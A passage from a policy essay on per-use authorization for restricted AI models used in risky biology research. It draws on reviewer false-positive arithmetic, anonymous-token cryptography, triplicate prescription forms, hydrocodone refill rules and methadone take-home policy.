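Very few requests from vetted scientists are likely to be malicious, so most of the requests that even a good reviewer refuses may be legitimate. As another illustration with invented numbers, suppose 1 request in 10,000 is malicious, and a reviewer catches 90% of malicious requests but also wrongly refuses 2% of legitimate ones.

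Suppose that 100 out of a million requests are malicious and the reviewer refuses 90 of them. The reviewer also refuses 2% of the other 999,900, which is 19,998. Only 90 of the 20,088 refusals, about 0.45%, are correct. For each malicious request refused, about 222 honest ones are refused too. Better vetting of applicants would lower the share of refusals that are correct, since it would make malicious requests rarer.

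False positives also add up over a project. If a legitimate project needs 50 approvals and each has an independent 2% chance of being wrongly refused, the chance of at least one wrongful refusal is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. With 5 approvals, it is about 10%, which is another reason to make the task or project the unit of authorization.

Several checks together could catch almost every attacker if they failed independently. For example, if each missed 10% of malicious requests, two would both miss 1%, and three would all miss 0.1%.

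But reviewers' errors are unlikely to be independent. A harmful project may look harmless when its requests are reviewed one at a time, and reviewers who read the same plausible explanation will tend to make the same mistake. As an extreme case, suppose 10% of harmful projects have a cover story that convinces every reviewer, and the first check stops the other 90%. The next 49 checks would then stop no more projects.

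A second reviewer could add protection by checking the log of what the scientist did with the last token, or by asking the laboratory head whether the project exists, instead of rereading the same form.

### Anonymous tokens

Scientists may not want a developer to have a record of everything they ask. Cryptographers have worked on this problem for decades, and their methods can limit how often people use a service without revealing who they are.

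The basic tool is a blind signature, which lets an issuer sign a token without seeing its number. In a simplified version, the issuer publishes two numbers, N and e, and keeps a third number, d, secret. The three are related so that raising something to the power e and then to the power d gives back the original, with all arithmetic done modulo N. The steps are:

1. The holder chooses a token number m and a random number r, and sends the issuer m × rᵉ. The random factor hides m.
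2. The issuer checks that the holder is eligible and raises what it received to the power d. The result is mᵈ × r.
3. The holder divides by r, which leaves mᵈ. This is a valid signature on m, although the issuer has never seen m.

When the holder spends the token, the server can verify the signature and add m to its list of spent numbers. Even if the server and the issuer compare records, they cannot tell which holder received that token.

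Privacy Pass, a web standard that Apple's tokens follow, works this way. *The Privacy Pass Architecture* (Davidson, Iyengar and Wood, 2024) divides the work among an attester that checks whether someone is eligible, an issuer that signs the token, and a website that accepts it. The website confirms that the token is unspent and learns that an eligible person made the request. Privacy Pass was originally meant to limit abusive traffic from anonymous users. The IETF's *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocols* describes two versions, one with blind signatures that anyone can verify and one with tokens that can be verified only with the issuer's secret key.

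Other schemes give each person several uses. *k-Times Anonymous Authentication* (Teranishi, Furukawa and Sako) describes one that keeps users anonymous unless they exceed the limit, in which case anyone can identify them. *Dynamic k-Times Anonymous Authentication* (Nguyen and Safavi-Naini, 2005) describes one that lets each service add or remove individual users. *How to Win the Clone Wars* (Camenisch, Hohenberger and colleagues, 2006) presents a scheme that limits the rate of use by giving users a fixed number of single-use tokens, which refresh automatically each period.

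In *ZK API Usage Credits*, Crapis and Buterin propose a system for anonymous payments to AI services that can identify only users who cheat by spending the same ticket on different messages. Each user has a secret number k, and each ticket has its own hidden number a. When the user spends a ticket on a message, the server receives x, which it can calculate from the message, and y = k + a × x. Together, x and y give one point on a line. Many lines pass through one point, so the server cannot work out k. If the user spends the same ticket on a different message, the server gets a second point on the same line and can solve for k, which identifies the user.

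For example, if k is 7 and a is 3, a message with x = 2 gives y = 13, and a message with x = 5 gives y = 22. The slope is (22 − 13) / (5 − 2) = 3, so k must be 13 − 3 × 2 = 7. The real system uses very large numbers. Once their secret is exposed, the user loses their deposit.

These methods are still developing. *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood, 2026) is a draft standard for credentials with a fixed number of unlinkable uses. The working group abandoned the draft in July because it could not find an attractive version that would protect this unlinkability against future quantum computers.

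For hazardous biology, the larger problem is that anonymity prevents monitoring. If the developer cannot tell whether two requests came from the same person, it cannot detect someone collecting the pieces of a dangerous project one at a time. It also has no name to give investigators. Under Crapis and Buterin's proposal, the service can destroy part of a user's deposit when a request breaks its rules, but this works only if a single request is recognizably harmful on its own.

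Anonymity may also protect scientists less than they expect. People who replied to the proposal pointed out that a user's questions can identify the user, as can the length and timing of the answers. An anonymous token would keep the scientist's name from the developer, who needs it, but the questions would still reveal the research. The scientist may care more about protecting that research, since an unpublished idea is often the most sensitive thing a scientist has.

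A compromise would be for the scientist's institution to give each project a pseudonym. The developer could link a project's requests and monitor them together, while the institution kept the scientist's name and disclosed it only if there were grounds for concern. The developer could also stop a suspicious project without learning who ran it, as long as the institution refused to issue the same person a new pseudonym. This would hide less than Privacy Pass does, and a scientist with two projects could still divide a harmful plan between them.

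## Single-use prescriptions and numbered forms

Several US states once ran a per-use scheme on paper. Doctors had to write prescriptions for the strongest medicines on special state forms, each valid for one prescription, and a state agency received a copy. These programs cut prescribing sharply. The launch of the painkiller OxyContin in 1996 and New York's 1989 decision to require the forms for common tranquilizers help explain how.

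### What each copy was for

California started the first of these triplicate programs in 1939. According to *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts* (Alpert, Evans and colleagues, 2021), a doctor prescribing a Schedule II drug filled in a state form, kept one copy and gave the patient the other two. The pharmacist kept one of those and sent the other to a state agency, which stored it in a database and looked for irregular prescribing. In California that copy went to law enforcement, according to Drug Topics.

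Investigators could use each copy differently. If a patient changed 30 tablets to 80, the doctor's copy would not match the pharmacy's. The pharmacy's copy also accounted for drugs no longer in stock. Only the state's copies could expose a patient who visited five doctors and five pharmacies, because no single doctor or pharmacist saw all the prescriptions.

A state could also control the blank forms. Under *SB 225* (1970), a state bill, the public safety department would give each prescriber serially numbered blanks free of charge, in groups of 100 and no more than one group at a time. Prescribers could not transfer the blanks, and they would have to keep their copies for three years and let officials inspect them. In an epidemic, accident or calamity, they could prescribe without the form if they wrote down why.

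A doctor with such a pad had up to 100 single-use permissions. Nobody at the state agency reviewed a prescription before the pharmacist filled it, so the agency influenced the doctor's decision mainly through the possibility of a later review. A token scheme for AI could be stricter by requiring approval for each task in advance.

In 2001, only 57.6% of California's physicians requested the forms, according to Alpert and colleagues, so the rest could not prescribe Schedule II opioids.

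Seven states ran full programs, and five of these were still in force when OxyContin went on sale:

| State | Triplicate program | In force at OxyContin's launch |
|---|---|---|
| California | 1939 to no later than 2004 | Yes |
| Illinois | 1961 to 2000 | Yes |
| Idaho | 1967 to 1997 | Yes |
| New York | 1972 to 2001 | Yes |
| Texas | 1982 to 1999 | Yes |
| Indiana | 1987 to 1994 | No |
| Michigan | 1988 to 1994 | No |

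### OxyContin in the triplicate states

Purdue Pharma launched OxyContin, a slow-release form of oxycodone, in January 1996. Each tablet contains enough oxycodone for 12 hours of pain relief. People who crushed or dissolved a tablet got the whole dose at once.

Before launching OxyContin, Purdue commissioned focus groups with doctors. Those in triplicate states expected to prescribe the drug rarely or never. They disliked the extra work and worried that the government would question how they treated pain. The report concluded that "the product should only be positioned to physicians in non-triplicate states". Alpert and colleagues obtained the report, along with Purdue's launch plan and budgets, through public records requests for documents from investigations and lawsuits.

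They then compared the five triplicate states with all the others, using a method called difference-in-differences. They measured how much the overdose death rate changed in each group after 1996, then subtracted the change in the triplicate states from the change in the others. If the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, the difference is the effect of the other states' greater exposure to OxyContin. The trends were similar before 1996.

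In 2000, suppliers shipped more than 2.5 times as much OxyContin per person to the other states as to the triplicate states. Hydrocodone is a similar painkiller, but most hydrocodone products were in Schedule III at the time and needed no triplicate form. Supplies of hydrocodone per person were nearly identical in the two groups, which makes it less likely that the OxyContin difference arose because doctors in the triplicate states were more cautious about opioids in general.

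The triplicate states had higher overdose death rates than the other states before the launch and lower rates within a few years of it. From 1996 to 2000, the other states averaged 5.46 overdose deaths per 100,000 people a year. Alpert and colleagues attribute 1.29 of these deaths to greater exposure, which implies that the rate would otherwise have been 4.17 and that exposure raised it by 31%. By the same method, exposure raised the rate by 68% from 2001 to 2010 and by 76% from 2011 to 2017. They estimate that the other states would have had 34% fewer overdose deaths over the whole period if those states had been triplicate states in 1996.

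### The form or the marketing

All five states had dropped their forms by 2004, but the gap in deaths between them and other states kept growing for another decade. The forms couldn't have deterred anyone after they were dropped, so something else must have sustained the gap.

Alpert and colleagues attribute this to marketing. Purdue told its sales staff to focus on the doctors who already prescribed the most, so states that started with few OxyContin prescriptions kept getting fewer sales visits. The researchers have no state-by-state figures for the launch years, but federal data from 2013 to 2016 show that drug companies gave doctors in the other states 44% to 71% more per resident in OxyContin-related payments, such as meals, travel and gifts.

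Indiana and Michigan provide the best test of whether the forms created a lasting habit of caution. Both states abolished their forms in 1994, and in 1995 their doctors still prescribed about as little oxycodone as doctors in the five triplicate states. But after 1996, their overdose deaths rose almost exactly as they did in states that had never used the forms.

Two states are a small sample, and their programs had lasted only six or seven years. But Texas had also started its program in the 1980s, and deaths there grew much more slowly. In *Understanding the demographics of the opioid overdose death crisis*, Powell (2025) considers another explanation, that Purdue focused on doctors who already prescribed its older painkiller MS Contin, but finds little evidence that this caused notable differences between states.

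The test shows that a form gives little protection after a state abolishes it. It can't separate the form's effect from that of marketing while the form is in use, because doctors in the triplicate states then had both more paperwork and, it seems, fewer sales visits. But the doctors in the focus groups were reluctant to prescribe the drug before Purdue had marketed it to anyone. The form probably caused that reluctance, and Purdue's response then made the form's effect much larger and longer-lasting.

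So the 34% is a poor guide to how much protection a single-use form gives by itself, because much of it depended on a company's decision to focus its heavy promotion of a dangerous product elsewhere.

### New York and the benzodiazepines

On January 1, 1989, New York began requiring triplicate forms for benzodiazepines, a family of drugs that includes Valium. Doctors prescribe these drugs for anxiety, insomnia and seizures, and federal law puts them in Schedule IV, which has much looser controls than the schedule for strong opioids. New Jersey made no such change, so researchers could use it for comparison.

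*A controlled study of the effects of state surveillance* (2004) followed about 126,000 adults in New York and 139,000 in New Jersey, all on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. Benzodiazepine use fell suddenly by 54.8% in New York and stayed down for the two years of the study, while use in New Jersey did not change. Among all New York residents, use fell by 44%, according to Patient Care's *Cutting Benzodiazepines Doesn't Lower Hip Fracture Risk*.

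State officials were pleased with the rule's results. The New York State Department of Health's *New York State's Regulation Placing Benzodiazepines on Triplicate Prescriptions* (1990) reports that about 3,400 patients whom the department suspected of diverting the drugs had obtained almost 250,000 prescriptions a year before the rule, or roughly 74 each. Their use fell by 95%. Suspected "pill mill" pharmacies dispensed 76% fewer prescriptions, street prices rose, and emergency admissions for benzodiazepine overdoses fell from 2,637 in 1988 to 1,617 in 1989.

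The department was judging its own rule, and its report compares New York only with itself in earlier years. Still, a 95% drop is too large to dismiss, and independent researchers also found that going from pharmacy to pharmacy nearly ended. The forms clearly made large-scale diversion harder.

The forms also reduced access for many patients who showed no sign of possible misuse. In *A controlled study*, these patients made up nearly 60% of the New York patients who took benzodiazepines before the rule. Patients with signs of possible misuse were somewhat more likely to stop treatment, but access fell by a substantially larger proportion among those without them.

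Simoni-Wastila, Ross-Degnan and colleagues (2004) studied 6,054 New York patients with chronic conditions that benzodiazepines treat effectively. Six months after the rule began, benzodiazepine use had fallen by 48% among these patients and by 60% among those with seizure disorders. The effects lasted through seven years of follow-up.

Some doctors switched patients from benzodiazepines to other drugs. Weintraub and colleagues reported in 1991 that prescriptions for older sedatives had risen in New York. *Changes in prescribing patterns in long-term care facilities* describes a substantial increase in the use of alternatives in a nursing home population, with no demonstrable reduction in adverse events. Simoni-Wastila and colleagues, however, found only a slight increase among their patients and concluded that many who lost benzodiazepines received no other drug in their place.

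These findings can be reconciled, because a large percentage rise in a rarely used drug can replace very little of a common one. Suppose doctors wrote 100 prescriptions for benzodiazepines and 5 for older sedatives. If benzodiazepine prescriptions fell to 45 and the others doubled to 10, the older sedatives would have replaced only 5 of the 55 lost prescriptions. The few patients who switched could still be worse off, since the older drugs were often more dangerous in overdose.

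### Who lost their prescriptions

Pearson and colleagues studied which New York patients lost appropriate prescriptions over the seven years after the rule. Patients in mostly Black neighborhoods lost them 1.8 times as often as patients in mostly white ones, and patients in mostly Hispanic neighborhoods lost them 1.6 times as often (O'Reilly, 2006, *Rx monitoring effect on minorities questioned*). Pearson thought doctors wrongly associated Black and Hispanic patients with abuse of the drugs. Before the rule, these patients had shown less problematic use than white patients.

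The researchers counted use as problematic if a patient filled prescriptions at two pharmacies within seven days, took the drug for more than 120 days, or took more than twice the recommended maximum dose. This definition is broad enough to include someone who took a benzodiazepine for years to control seizures, so the figures may miss some of the harm to people with good reasons for long-term use.

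State health officials estimated that 300,000 New Yorkers had taken benzodiazepines for at least a year and were dependent on them or at great risk of becoming so. Stopping could have helped some of these people. But *An Empirical Review of the Impact of Triplicate Prescription of Benzodiazepines* cites studies in which patients with legitimate needs lost the drugs, often abruptly. Sudden withdrawal can cause seizures.

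Officials were especially concerned about older patients, and many doctors expected that lower benzodiazepine use would mean fewer falls and broken hips. Wagner, Ross-Degnan and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Effect of New York State regulatory action on benzodiazepine prescribing*, using records from more than 93,000 Medicaid patients in New York and New Jersey. Use in New York fell by about 60%, but they found no significant change in the risk of hip fracture. They lacked data on doses and race, so the result is somewhat uncertain. Even so, if benzodiazepines had been causing a large share of the fractures, a fall in use that large should have noticeably reduced the risk.

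### Order forms and explosives coupons

Two other federal schemes use single-use forms, and both govern purchases by people whom the government has already approved.

Pharmacies, hospitals and other DEA registrants use Form 222 to order Schedule I and II drugs from one another. A registered buyer has standing access to the supply system but needs a new form for each order. This form also used to come in triplicate, and suppliers mailed a copy of each completed order to a local DEA office. DEA's *New Single-Sheet Format for U.S. Official Order Form* (2019) replaced it with a single sheet and ended the mailing requirement. Policy & Medicine's *DEA Amends Regulations Applicable to Registrants Ordering Certain Controlled Substances* (2019) predicted that ending the mailing would save suppliers money. Registrants had to stop using the old forms by October 30, 2021, according to FDA Law Blog's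 *DEA Tweaks Order Form Requirement* (2021).

The DEA could probably do without the mailed copy of Form 222 because manufacturers and distributors already report their Schedule II transactions to a national database. Nobody appears to have measured how much diversion the form prevents by itself, and the database would make that effect hard to isolate.

The limited explosives permit is closer to an authorization that is used up. Congress created it in the Safe Explosives Act of 2002, after Senator Herb Kohl complained that in some states it was easier to get enough explosives to destroy a house than to buy a gun (Federal Register, *Implementation of the Safe Explosives Act*, 2003). The permit lets its holder receive explosives up to six times in 12 months, from sellers in the same state, according to the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF).

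The permit holder gets six numbered coupons printed with the holder's name, address and permit number. For each purchase, the holder attaches one original coupon to a transaction report, and ATF rules forbid the seller to hand over explosives without the coupon. The seller therefore acts as a second check, like a pharmacist. Each coupon covers one delivery of any size, so this scheme also leaves the amount to be decided separately.

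The number of permit holders has fallen significantly since the government last renewed the reporting requirement, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). One possible reason is that regular buyers prefer a full user permit, which has no six-purchase limit. If so, the coupons mostly suit people who seldom need explosives, while people who use explosives for a living choose standing access. No study appears to have tested whether the coupons prevent misuse.

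### From numbered paper to electronic prescriptions

California replaced its triplicate prescription forms but still numbers its paper forms. Since 2019, each form for a controlled drug has needed a unique serial number, which the pharmacy reports to the state's prescription database, as Nossaman's *More Time for Serialized Prescription Forms* explains. If the same number appears twice, someone has copied the form.

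The law at first made no allowance for forms that doctors already had, and the California Medical Association (2019) warned of serious disruption to patient care. The state pharmacy board said it would not prioritize enforcement against pharmacists who accepted forms that had been valid the month before. Legislators soon added a transition period, and in *AB 149* (2019) the California Department of Justice told prescribers that the forms would also need barcodes from January 2020.

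With electronic prescribing, the doctor sends the prescription straight to a pharmacy, so the patient has no paper to copy or alter. New York's rules, which NetCE reproduces, provide for digital signatures, which would protect an AI token against forgery and changes in the same way.

The signature doesn't prevent reuse, so the pharmacy still has to mark the prescription as filled. It also doesn't help when a real doctor signs prescriptions for money.

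Electronic prescribing may also remove much of what made triplicate forms discourage prescribing. Alpert and colleagues quote an earlier argument that paper forms were "tangible reminders of such scrutiny", and would therefore reduce prescribing more than an electronic system that doctors hardly notice. This fits the complaints doctors made to Purdue about both the scrutiny and the trouble of filling in the forms. A good electronic system keeps the protection against forgery but saves most of that trouble, so it should discourage fewer prescriptions, both honest and dishonest.

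### What this means for AI models

Triplicate forms reduced prescribing mostly by discouraging doctors from writing prescriptions. Use fell by 60% among seizure patients in New York, though no official had examined them and decided that this use was unnecessary. A per-use scheme for restricted models would probably also discourage requests, including many from honest scientists, before anyone had reviewed them.

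New York's forms affected suspected diverters more than other patients, but a state agency with copies of every prescription could easily notice someone who collected 74 in a year. A person seeking help with a biological weapon might need only a few answers from a model, and the record of those uses would look much like an honest researcher's. Per-use authorization for AI would therefore be less selective in deterring misuse, but it could discourage users in general just as much.

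Who does the paperwork also matters. In New York, doctors had to fill out the forms and risk investigation, while patients lost the most when a doctor decided not to prescribe. A scientist who requests a model for an important experiment has a stronger reason than those doctors did to finish the form. If a laboratory head or university administrator has to submit it instead, legitimate requests could again go unsubmitted, especially those from junior researchers and people the administrator doesn't know well.

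Software could make the form very short and approve most requests immediately. That would save honest users effort, but it would also remove most of the deterrent, so the scheme would have to rely on catching bad requests. An AI developer has a commercial reason to do this, because it loses revenue when customers give up. Purdue had a similar incentive, and its 1999 budget set aside $750,000 for a program to influence the rules on opioid prescribing in triplicate states.

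A developer that introduced per-use grants might see requests for a restricted model fall by half. New York's health department counted a fall in prescriptions as a success, and researchers later used individual patient records to find out how many of the patients had shown no sign of misuse. The developer could avoid this mistake by recording who used the model before the change and asking those who stopped why they did.

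## Refill limits and take-home doses

New York's forms made each prescription more trouble to write, whereas a refill limit makes the permission run out sooner, so someone has to decide more often whether the patient should get more of the drug. US regulators tightened these limits for a common painkiller in 2014 and loosened them for methadone in 2020, and researchers have studied both changes.

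### The refill rules

Schedule II prescriptions cannot be refilled. For Schedule III and IV drugs, the statute on govinfo allows up to five refills within six months of the date on the prescription, after which the practitioner has to renew it. One decision by a doctor can therefore release a Schedule III drug six times but a Schedule II drug only once.

The DEA's *Issuance of Multiple Prescriptions for Schedule II Controlled Substances* allows doctors to soften the Schedule II rule by giving a patient several prescriptions for the same drug at once, to be filled one after another, for up to 90 days' supply in total. The doctor must first conclude that this creates no undue risk of diversion or abuse. The regulation (DEA, 2013) also states that it does not encourage doctors to see patients only once every 90 days. A doctor who writes three 30-day prescriptions in one appointment makes one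 decision, but the patient still collects the tablets in three installments.

### Hydrocodone loses its refills

Until October 2014, pills that combined the opioid hydrocodone with a milder painkiller such as acetaminophen were in Schedule III. According to *More Restrictive DEA Scheduling of Hydrocodone Combination Products* (Walley, 2016), they were among the country's most commonly prescribed painkillers and were involved in more than 100,000 emergency department visits in 2011. The DEA then moved them to Schedule II, which ended refills nationwide at once. Doctors could also no longer prescribe the pills by telephone or fax, as Michigan Medicine points out, so the change tests the effect of making renewal harder in general, not just of banning refills.

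Jones, Lurie and Throckmorton (2016) compared pharmacy records for the 12 months before and after the move. Hydrocodone prescriptions fell by 22% and tablets by 16%. Both had already been declining slowly, so the researchers also estimated the drop relative to the earlier trend. In an interview with the FDA, Lurie put it at 21 million prescriptions (17%) and 905 million tablets (13%).

The Hospitalist reported that lost refills accounted for 74% of the fall in prescriptions. Doctors could have offset this loss by writing a new prescription for each lost refill, but in millions of cases either the patient didn't ask for one or the doctor didn't write it. Lurie acknowledged that the study could not show whether those patients didn't need the drug or went without relief.

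After the same adjustment for earlier trends, prescriptions for all opioids fell by 14 million and tablets by 750 million. By subtraction, other opioids replaced about a third of the lost hydrocodone prescriptions but only about a sixth of the lost tablets. These figures come from pharmacies, so they exclude purchases on illicit online markets.

Rescheduling hydrocodone also affected patients with cancer. *Effects of Hydrocodone Rescheduling on Pain Management Practices* reports that among older women with early breast cancer, the share using hydrocodone fell from about 55% to nearly 40%, while the share using other opioids rose from about 43% to 50%. *Pain-Related Emergency Department Visits and Hospitalizations Following Hydrocodone Rescheduling* found a modest rise in hospital visits coded for cancer pain among older adults with metastatic lung cancer. The study's broader measures of pain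 did not rise in the same way, so the rise in coded visits is weak evidence of harm.

### Larger first prescriptions

The average hydrocodone prescription also grew by about 8%, since the number of tablets fell by 16% and the number of prescriptions by 22% (0.84 ÷ 0.78 ≈ 1.08). Refills may already have been smaller than first prescriptions, which would explain part of the increase.

Habbouche and colleagues (2018) found clearer evidence in insurance claims for 21,955 patients who had common operations at 75 Michigan hospitals. After the change, the first opioid prescription after surgery grew by the equivalent of seven hydrocodone tablets. The refill rate fell by about 5 percentage points, and the total amount patients received in 30 days did not change significantly. Surgeons seem to have prescribed more at the start to cover what some patients would otherwise have received as refills.

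The increase varied a lot by operation. Michigan OPEN's *Association of Hydrocodone Schedule Change With Opioid Prescriptions Following Surgery* reports increases equivalent to about 25 of the same tablets after heart surgery, about 13 after spine surgery and about 4 after orthopedic surgery. Patients who had not been taking opioids got about 3 more tablets, and occasional users got about 12 more.

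Nobody knows on the day of the operation which patients will need a refill, so surgeons gave extra tablets to many who would never have asked for one. For every 100 patients, they prescribed about 700 more tablets at the start and avoided about 5 refills, or around 140 extra tablets for each avoided refill. Other people could misuse the tablets that patients didn't take.

Not every study found this. *Postoperative opioid prescribing practices and the impact of the hydrocodone schedule change* (2018) found that surgeons moved from hydrocodone toward oxycodone and tramadol, but the average amount of opioid prescribed did not change for most procedures. The Michigan result also seems at odds with the national figures, in which surgeons prescribed 30.8% fewer hydrocodone tablets. Switching may explain much of that gap, because replacing hydrocodone with oxycodone would lower the national hydrocodone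 figures but not the Michigan total, which includes all opioids.

The incentive to ask for more is the same one a shopkeeper faces when deciding how much stock to order. Suppose someone needs D uses a year and asks for n at a time. Each request costs K in time and trouble, and keeping one spare use for a year costs h. The person makes D/n requests and has n/2 spare uses on average, so the yearly cost is:

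K × D/n + h × n/2

This is lowest when n = √(2KD/h). If each request becomes four times as much trouble, the best request size doubles and the number of requests halves. An issuer who makes renewal harder therefore gets fewer chances to refuse, and each approval covers more.

### Caps on first prescriptions

By the end of 2018, 26 states had limited initial opioid prescriptions for short-term pain, most often to a seven-day supply. *Can Policy Affect Initiation of Addictive Substance Use?* (Sacks, Hollingsworth and colleagues, 2019) compared states with and without these laws, using a national insurer's claims for patients who had filled no opioid prescription in the previous year.

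The caps made first opioid prescriptions 20% less likely to exceed seven days and shortened them by about half a day on average. But doctors also wrote more short prescriptions, so the rate of new prescriptions rose by 4% and the total amount of opioids dispensed to new patients rose by 6%. Sacks and colleagues suggest that doctors may have taken the legal limit as a sign that anything below it was safe.

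A seven-day cap also required no change from most doctors, because even in states without a limit, 80% of first prescriptions were already for seven days or fewer. Dentists' prescriptions had a median length of three days, and *Association Between State Opioid Prescribing Limits and Duration of Opioid Prescriptions* reports that the caps did not change that median.

Later research gives less reason to expect an increase, but it doesn't show that caps work. Fry, Jeffery and colleagues (2024), in *Changes in Postpartum Opioid Prescribing After Implementation of State Opioid Prescribing Limits*, studied almost 1.6 million births and found no significant change in the number, length or strength of prescriptions. Their estimates were very imprecise, ranging from 132 fewer oxycodone tablets per birth to 72 more.

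West Virginia tried limits closer to what doctors in each setting already prescribed. Its 2018 law allowed seven days for adults in ordinary outpatient care, four in emergency departments and three for children. *Opioid Prescribing Patterns After Imposition of Setting-Specific Limits on Prescription Duration* (Allen, Pollini and colleagues, 2024) found that among Medicaid patients, the share of prescriptions over the limit fell by 57% for adult outpatients, 37% in emergency departments and 26% for children. Adult outpatients were also slightly less likely to get a second prescription within 30 days, so doctors don't seem to have made up the difference later. But the researchers had no comparison state and did not check whether doctors started more patients on opioids, the problem Sacks and colleagues found. Another team studying the same law found no effect on average prescription length.

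### Methadone and the supervised dose

Methadone treatment used to come close to requiring permission for every dose. Methadone is a long-acting opioid that treats addiction to heroin and other opioids, and only federally certified clinics may dispense it for that purpose. About 1,800 clinics treat roughly 400,000 people a year, according to Columbia University's *No Spike in Overdoses with COVID-era Expansion of Methadone Access*.

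Before the pandemic, most methadone patients had to visit a clinic five or six mornings a week and take the dose while staff watched, as Harris, Long and colleagues (2025) explain in *Methadone-involved overdose deaths in urban and rural communities*. This is much stricter than prescribing a bottle of tablets, because a patient who swallows the dose at the clinic has nothing left to sell or give away. Patients could gradually earn doses to take home. During the first 90 days they could get one a week, plus one for a day when the clinic was closed, and they could get a two-week supply only after a year.

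Some rural patients drove 45 minutes each way, so six visits a week took nine hours of driving.

In March 2020, the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), the federal agency responsible for the clinics, relaxed the rules to reduce the spread of COVID-19. If their state agreed, clinics could give stable patients up to 28 days of doses and less stable patients up to 14. A stable patient who lived 45 minutes away each way could cut their travel from 36 hours every four weeks to an hour and a half.

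### Deaths after the change

Deaths involving methadone jumped almost exactly when the rules changed, and researchers disagree about why. Kaufman, Kennalley and colleagues (2023) found in *Examination of methadone involved overdoses during the COVID-19 pandemic* that the death rate rose 48%, from 6.5 per million people in 2019 to 9.6 in 2020. The number of patients in methadone treatment fell 24% over the same period, so growth in treatment does not explain the rise. States whose clinics received more methadone per person also had more methadone deaths.

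But overdose deaths of all kinds rose sharply that spring as illegally made fentanyl spread. Jones, who led the hydrocodone study, examined the methadone deaths with other colleagues in 2022. They found that monthly methadone deaths rose by 94 in March 2020 and showed no significant trend after that, according to Healio (2022). Methadone's share of overdose deaths fell at similar rates before and after that month. Merrill took these results as support for keeping the new rules in *Relaxed Federal Methadone Take-home Policy Not Associated With Methadone-related Deaths*.

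Fentanyl can't easily explain all of the increase in methadone deaths. In *Methadone-involved overdose deaths in the United States* (2023), Kleinman and Sanches estimated that methadone deaths rose by 105 a month from April 2020, and about half of the increase was in deaths that did not involve fentanyl or other synthetic opioids. Harris and colleagues also found that methadone deaths and other overdose deaths had not moved together before the pandemic, so the other deaths are a poor guide to what would have happened to methadone deaths without the new rules.

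The timing of methadone overdose deaths doesn't settle whether the take-home policy contributed to them. *Racial, Ethnic, and Sex Differences in Methadone-Involved Overdose Deaths* reports a single jump of 115 deaths in April 2020, followed by a steady decline. If take-home doses were building up in homes and reaching other people, one might expect deaths to keep climbing as more clinics adopted the policy. But a lasting jump could also come from a policy that many clinics adopted within weeks.

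Comparing states is more informative because the pandemic and fentanyl affected both groups. *Methadone Take-Home Policies and Associated Mortality* (Harris, 2024) compared states that allowed the extra doses with states that did not, and found no sign that the policy increased methadone deaths. *U.S. states opting out of expanded methadone take-home policies and associated mortality* (Roy, Buonora and colleagues, 2025) compared Ohio, Indiana and Florida, which adopted the new rules and later withdrew, with 16 states that kept them, and found that withdrawing made no detectable difference to deaths.

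Roy and colleagues detected no difference, but their study could have missed a large one. After adjusting for other overdoses, they estimated that withdrawal changed the quarterly death rate by between −0.13 and +0.11 per 100,000 people. The national rate in 2020 was about 0.24 a quarter on Kaufman and colleagues' figures, so the study could not rule out a change of roughly half in either direction. The extra doses probably did not cause most of the 2020 jump, but they may have caused some of it.

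Trends in deaths may also have differed by area. Harris and colleagues found that in large cities monthly deaths fell after the initial jump, while in counties centered on small towns an earlier decline stopped.

### Retention and diversion

Supporters of take-home doses hoped that patients would stay in treatment longer if it took less of their time. *Retention and critical outcomes among new methadone maintenance patients* (Williams, Krawczyk and colleagues, 2023) compared people who started treatment at nine clinics after the change with people who started a year earlier. Six-month retention was 60% in both groups, according to a research summary from NYU. Roy and colleagues cite other work in which patients with more take-home doses were less likely to stop treatment. The pandemic gave people many new reasons to drop out, so the change could have had some benefit even though retention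 was equal.

Earlier studies that Harris and colleagues reviewed found little misuse or diversion of the extra doses, and patients were more satisfied. But Kaufman and colleagues note that Vermont's medical examiner traced the methadone in two-thirds of methadone-related deaths to diversion, and that methadone overdose deaths dropped markedly in England and Scotland when those countries introduced supervised dosing. Supervision probably saves some lives, but the American experience suggests that not every patient needs it nearly every day.

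### The 2024 rule

SAMHSA decided to keep the change. Federal Register's *Medications for the Treatment of Opioid Use Disorder* (2024) finalized rules that the government had proposed in December 2022, and SAMHSA's *42 CFR Part 8 Final Rule* describes them as the first substantial update in more than 20 years. Wellpoint's *Medication for Opioid Use Disorder (MOUD)* (2025) gives the new limits, which allow far more doses much earlier:

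| Day of treatment | Most take-home doses under the old schedule | Most take-home doses since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 a week | 7 |
| 20 | 1 a week | 14 |
| 60 | 1 a week | 28 |
| 200 | 3 a week | 28 |
| 400 | 14 days' supply | 28 |

*The old schedule also allowed a dose for a day when the clinic was closed.*

These take-home limits are maximums, and clinic staff decide what each patient gets. According to SAMHSA, staff must consider whether the patient has recently diverted medication, can store doses safely or has serious behavioral problems, and must record their reasons. States can set stricter rules.

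### What padding would look like for an AI model

Scientists who had to apply for each use of a restricted model would probably pad their requests even more than surgeons did. Spare tablets cost money and have to be stored safely, but spare runs of a protein design tool cost the holder nothing unless the developer charges for them. The holding cost h in the stock formula is then close to zero, so the best request is the largest one the issuer will approve. If the issuer responded by requiring longer forms, scientists would pad their requests even more.

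The issuer has an advantage over a pharmacist because a server can count unused runs and cancel them as soon as the task ends. Leftover tablets can sit in a bathroom cabinet for years. If a laboratory keeps asking for 200 designs and using 60, the issuer could approve 80 next time and offer a top-up within minutes if the scientists run short. The top-up has to be fast, or the laboratory will go back to asking for 200.

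If most tasks take 60 calls and the issuer caps use at 500, the cap will rarely stop anyone, and scientists may come to see 500 as a normal request. West Virginia's approach suggests setting a separate cap for each kind of work, a little above what honest users need.

### How often a grant should run out

Access to a restricted model should expire when the reviewer has something new to look at, usually the log of a finished task. A scientist whose task takes a month should not have to reapply every week, because the reviewer would learn almost nothing from the second, third and fourth forms.

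Bundled approval could spare users some of those forms. Suppose a vaccine project needs 600 designs. The issuer could approve all 600 after one application but release them in three batches of 200, much as a doctor can write three prescriptions for a patient to fill in turn. Before releasing each new batch, software could compare the log with the stated purpose and call in a reviewer if they didn't match. A dishonest applicant would get at most 200 designs before the first check.

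### Earning a longer grant

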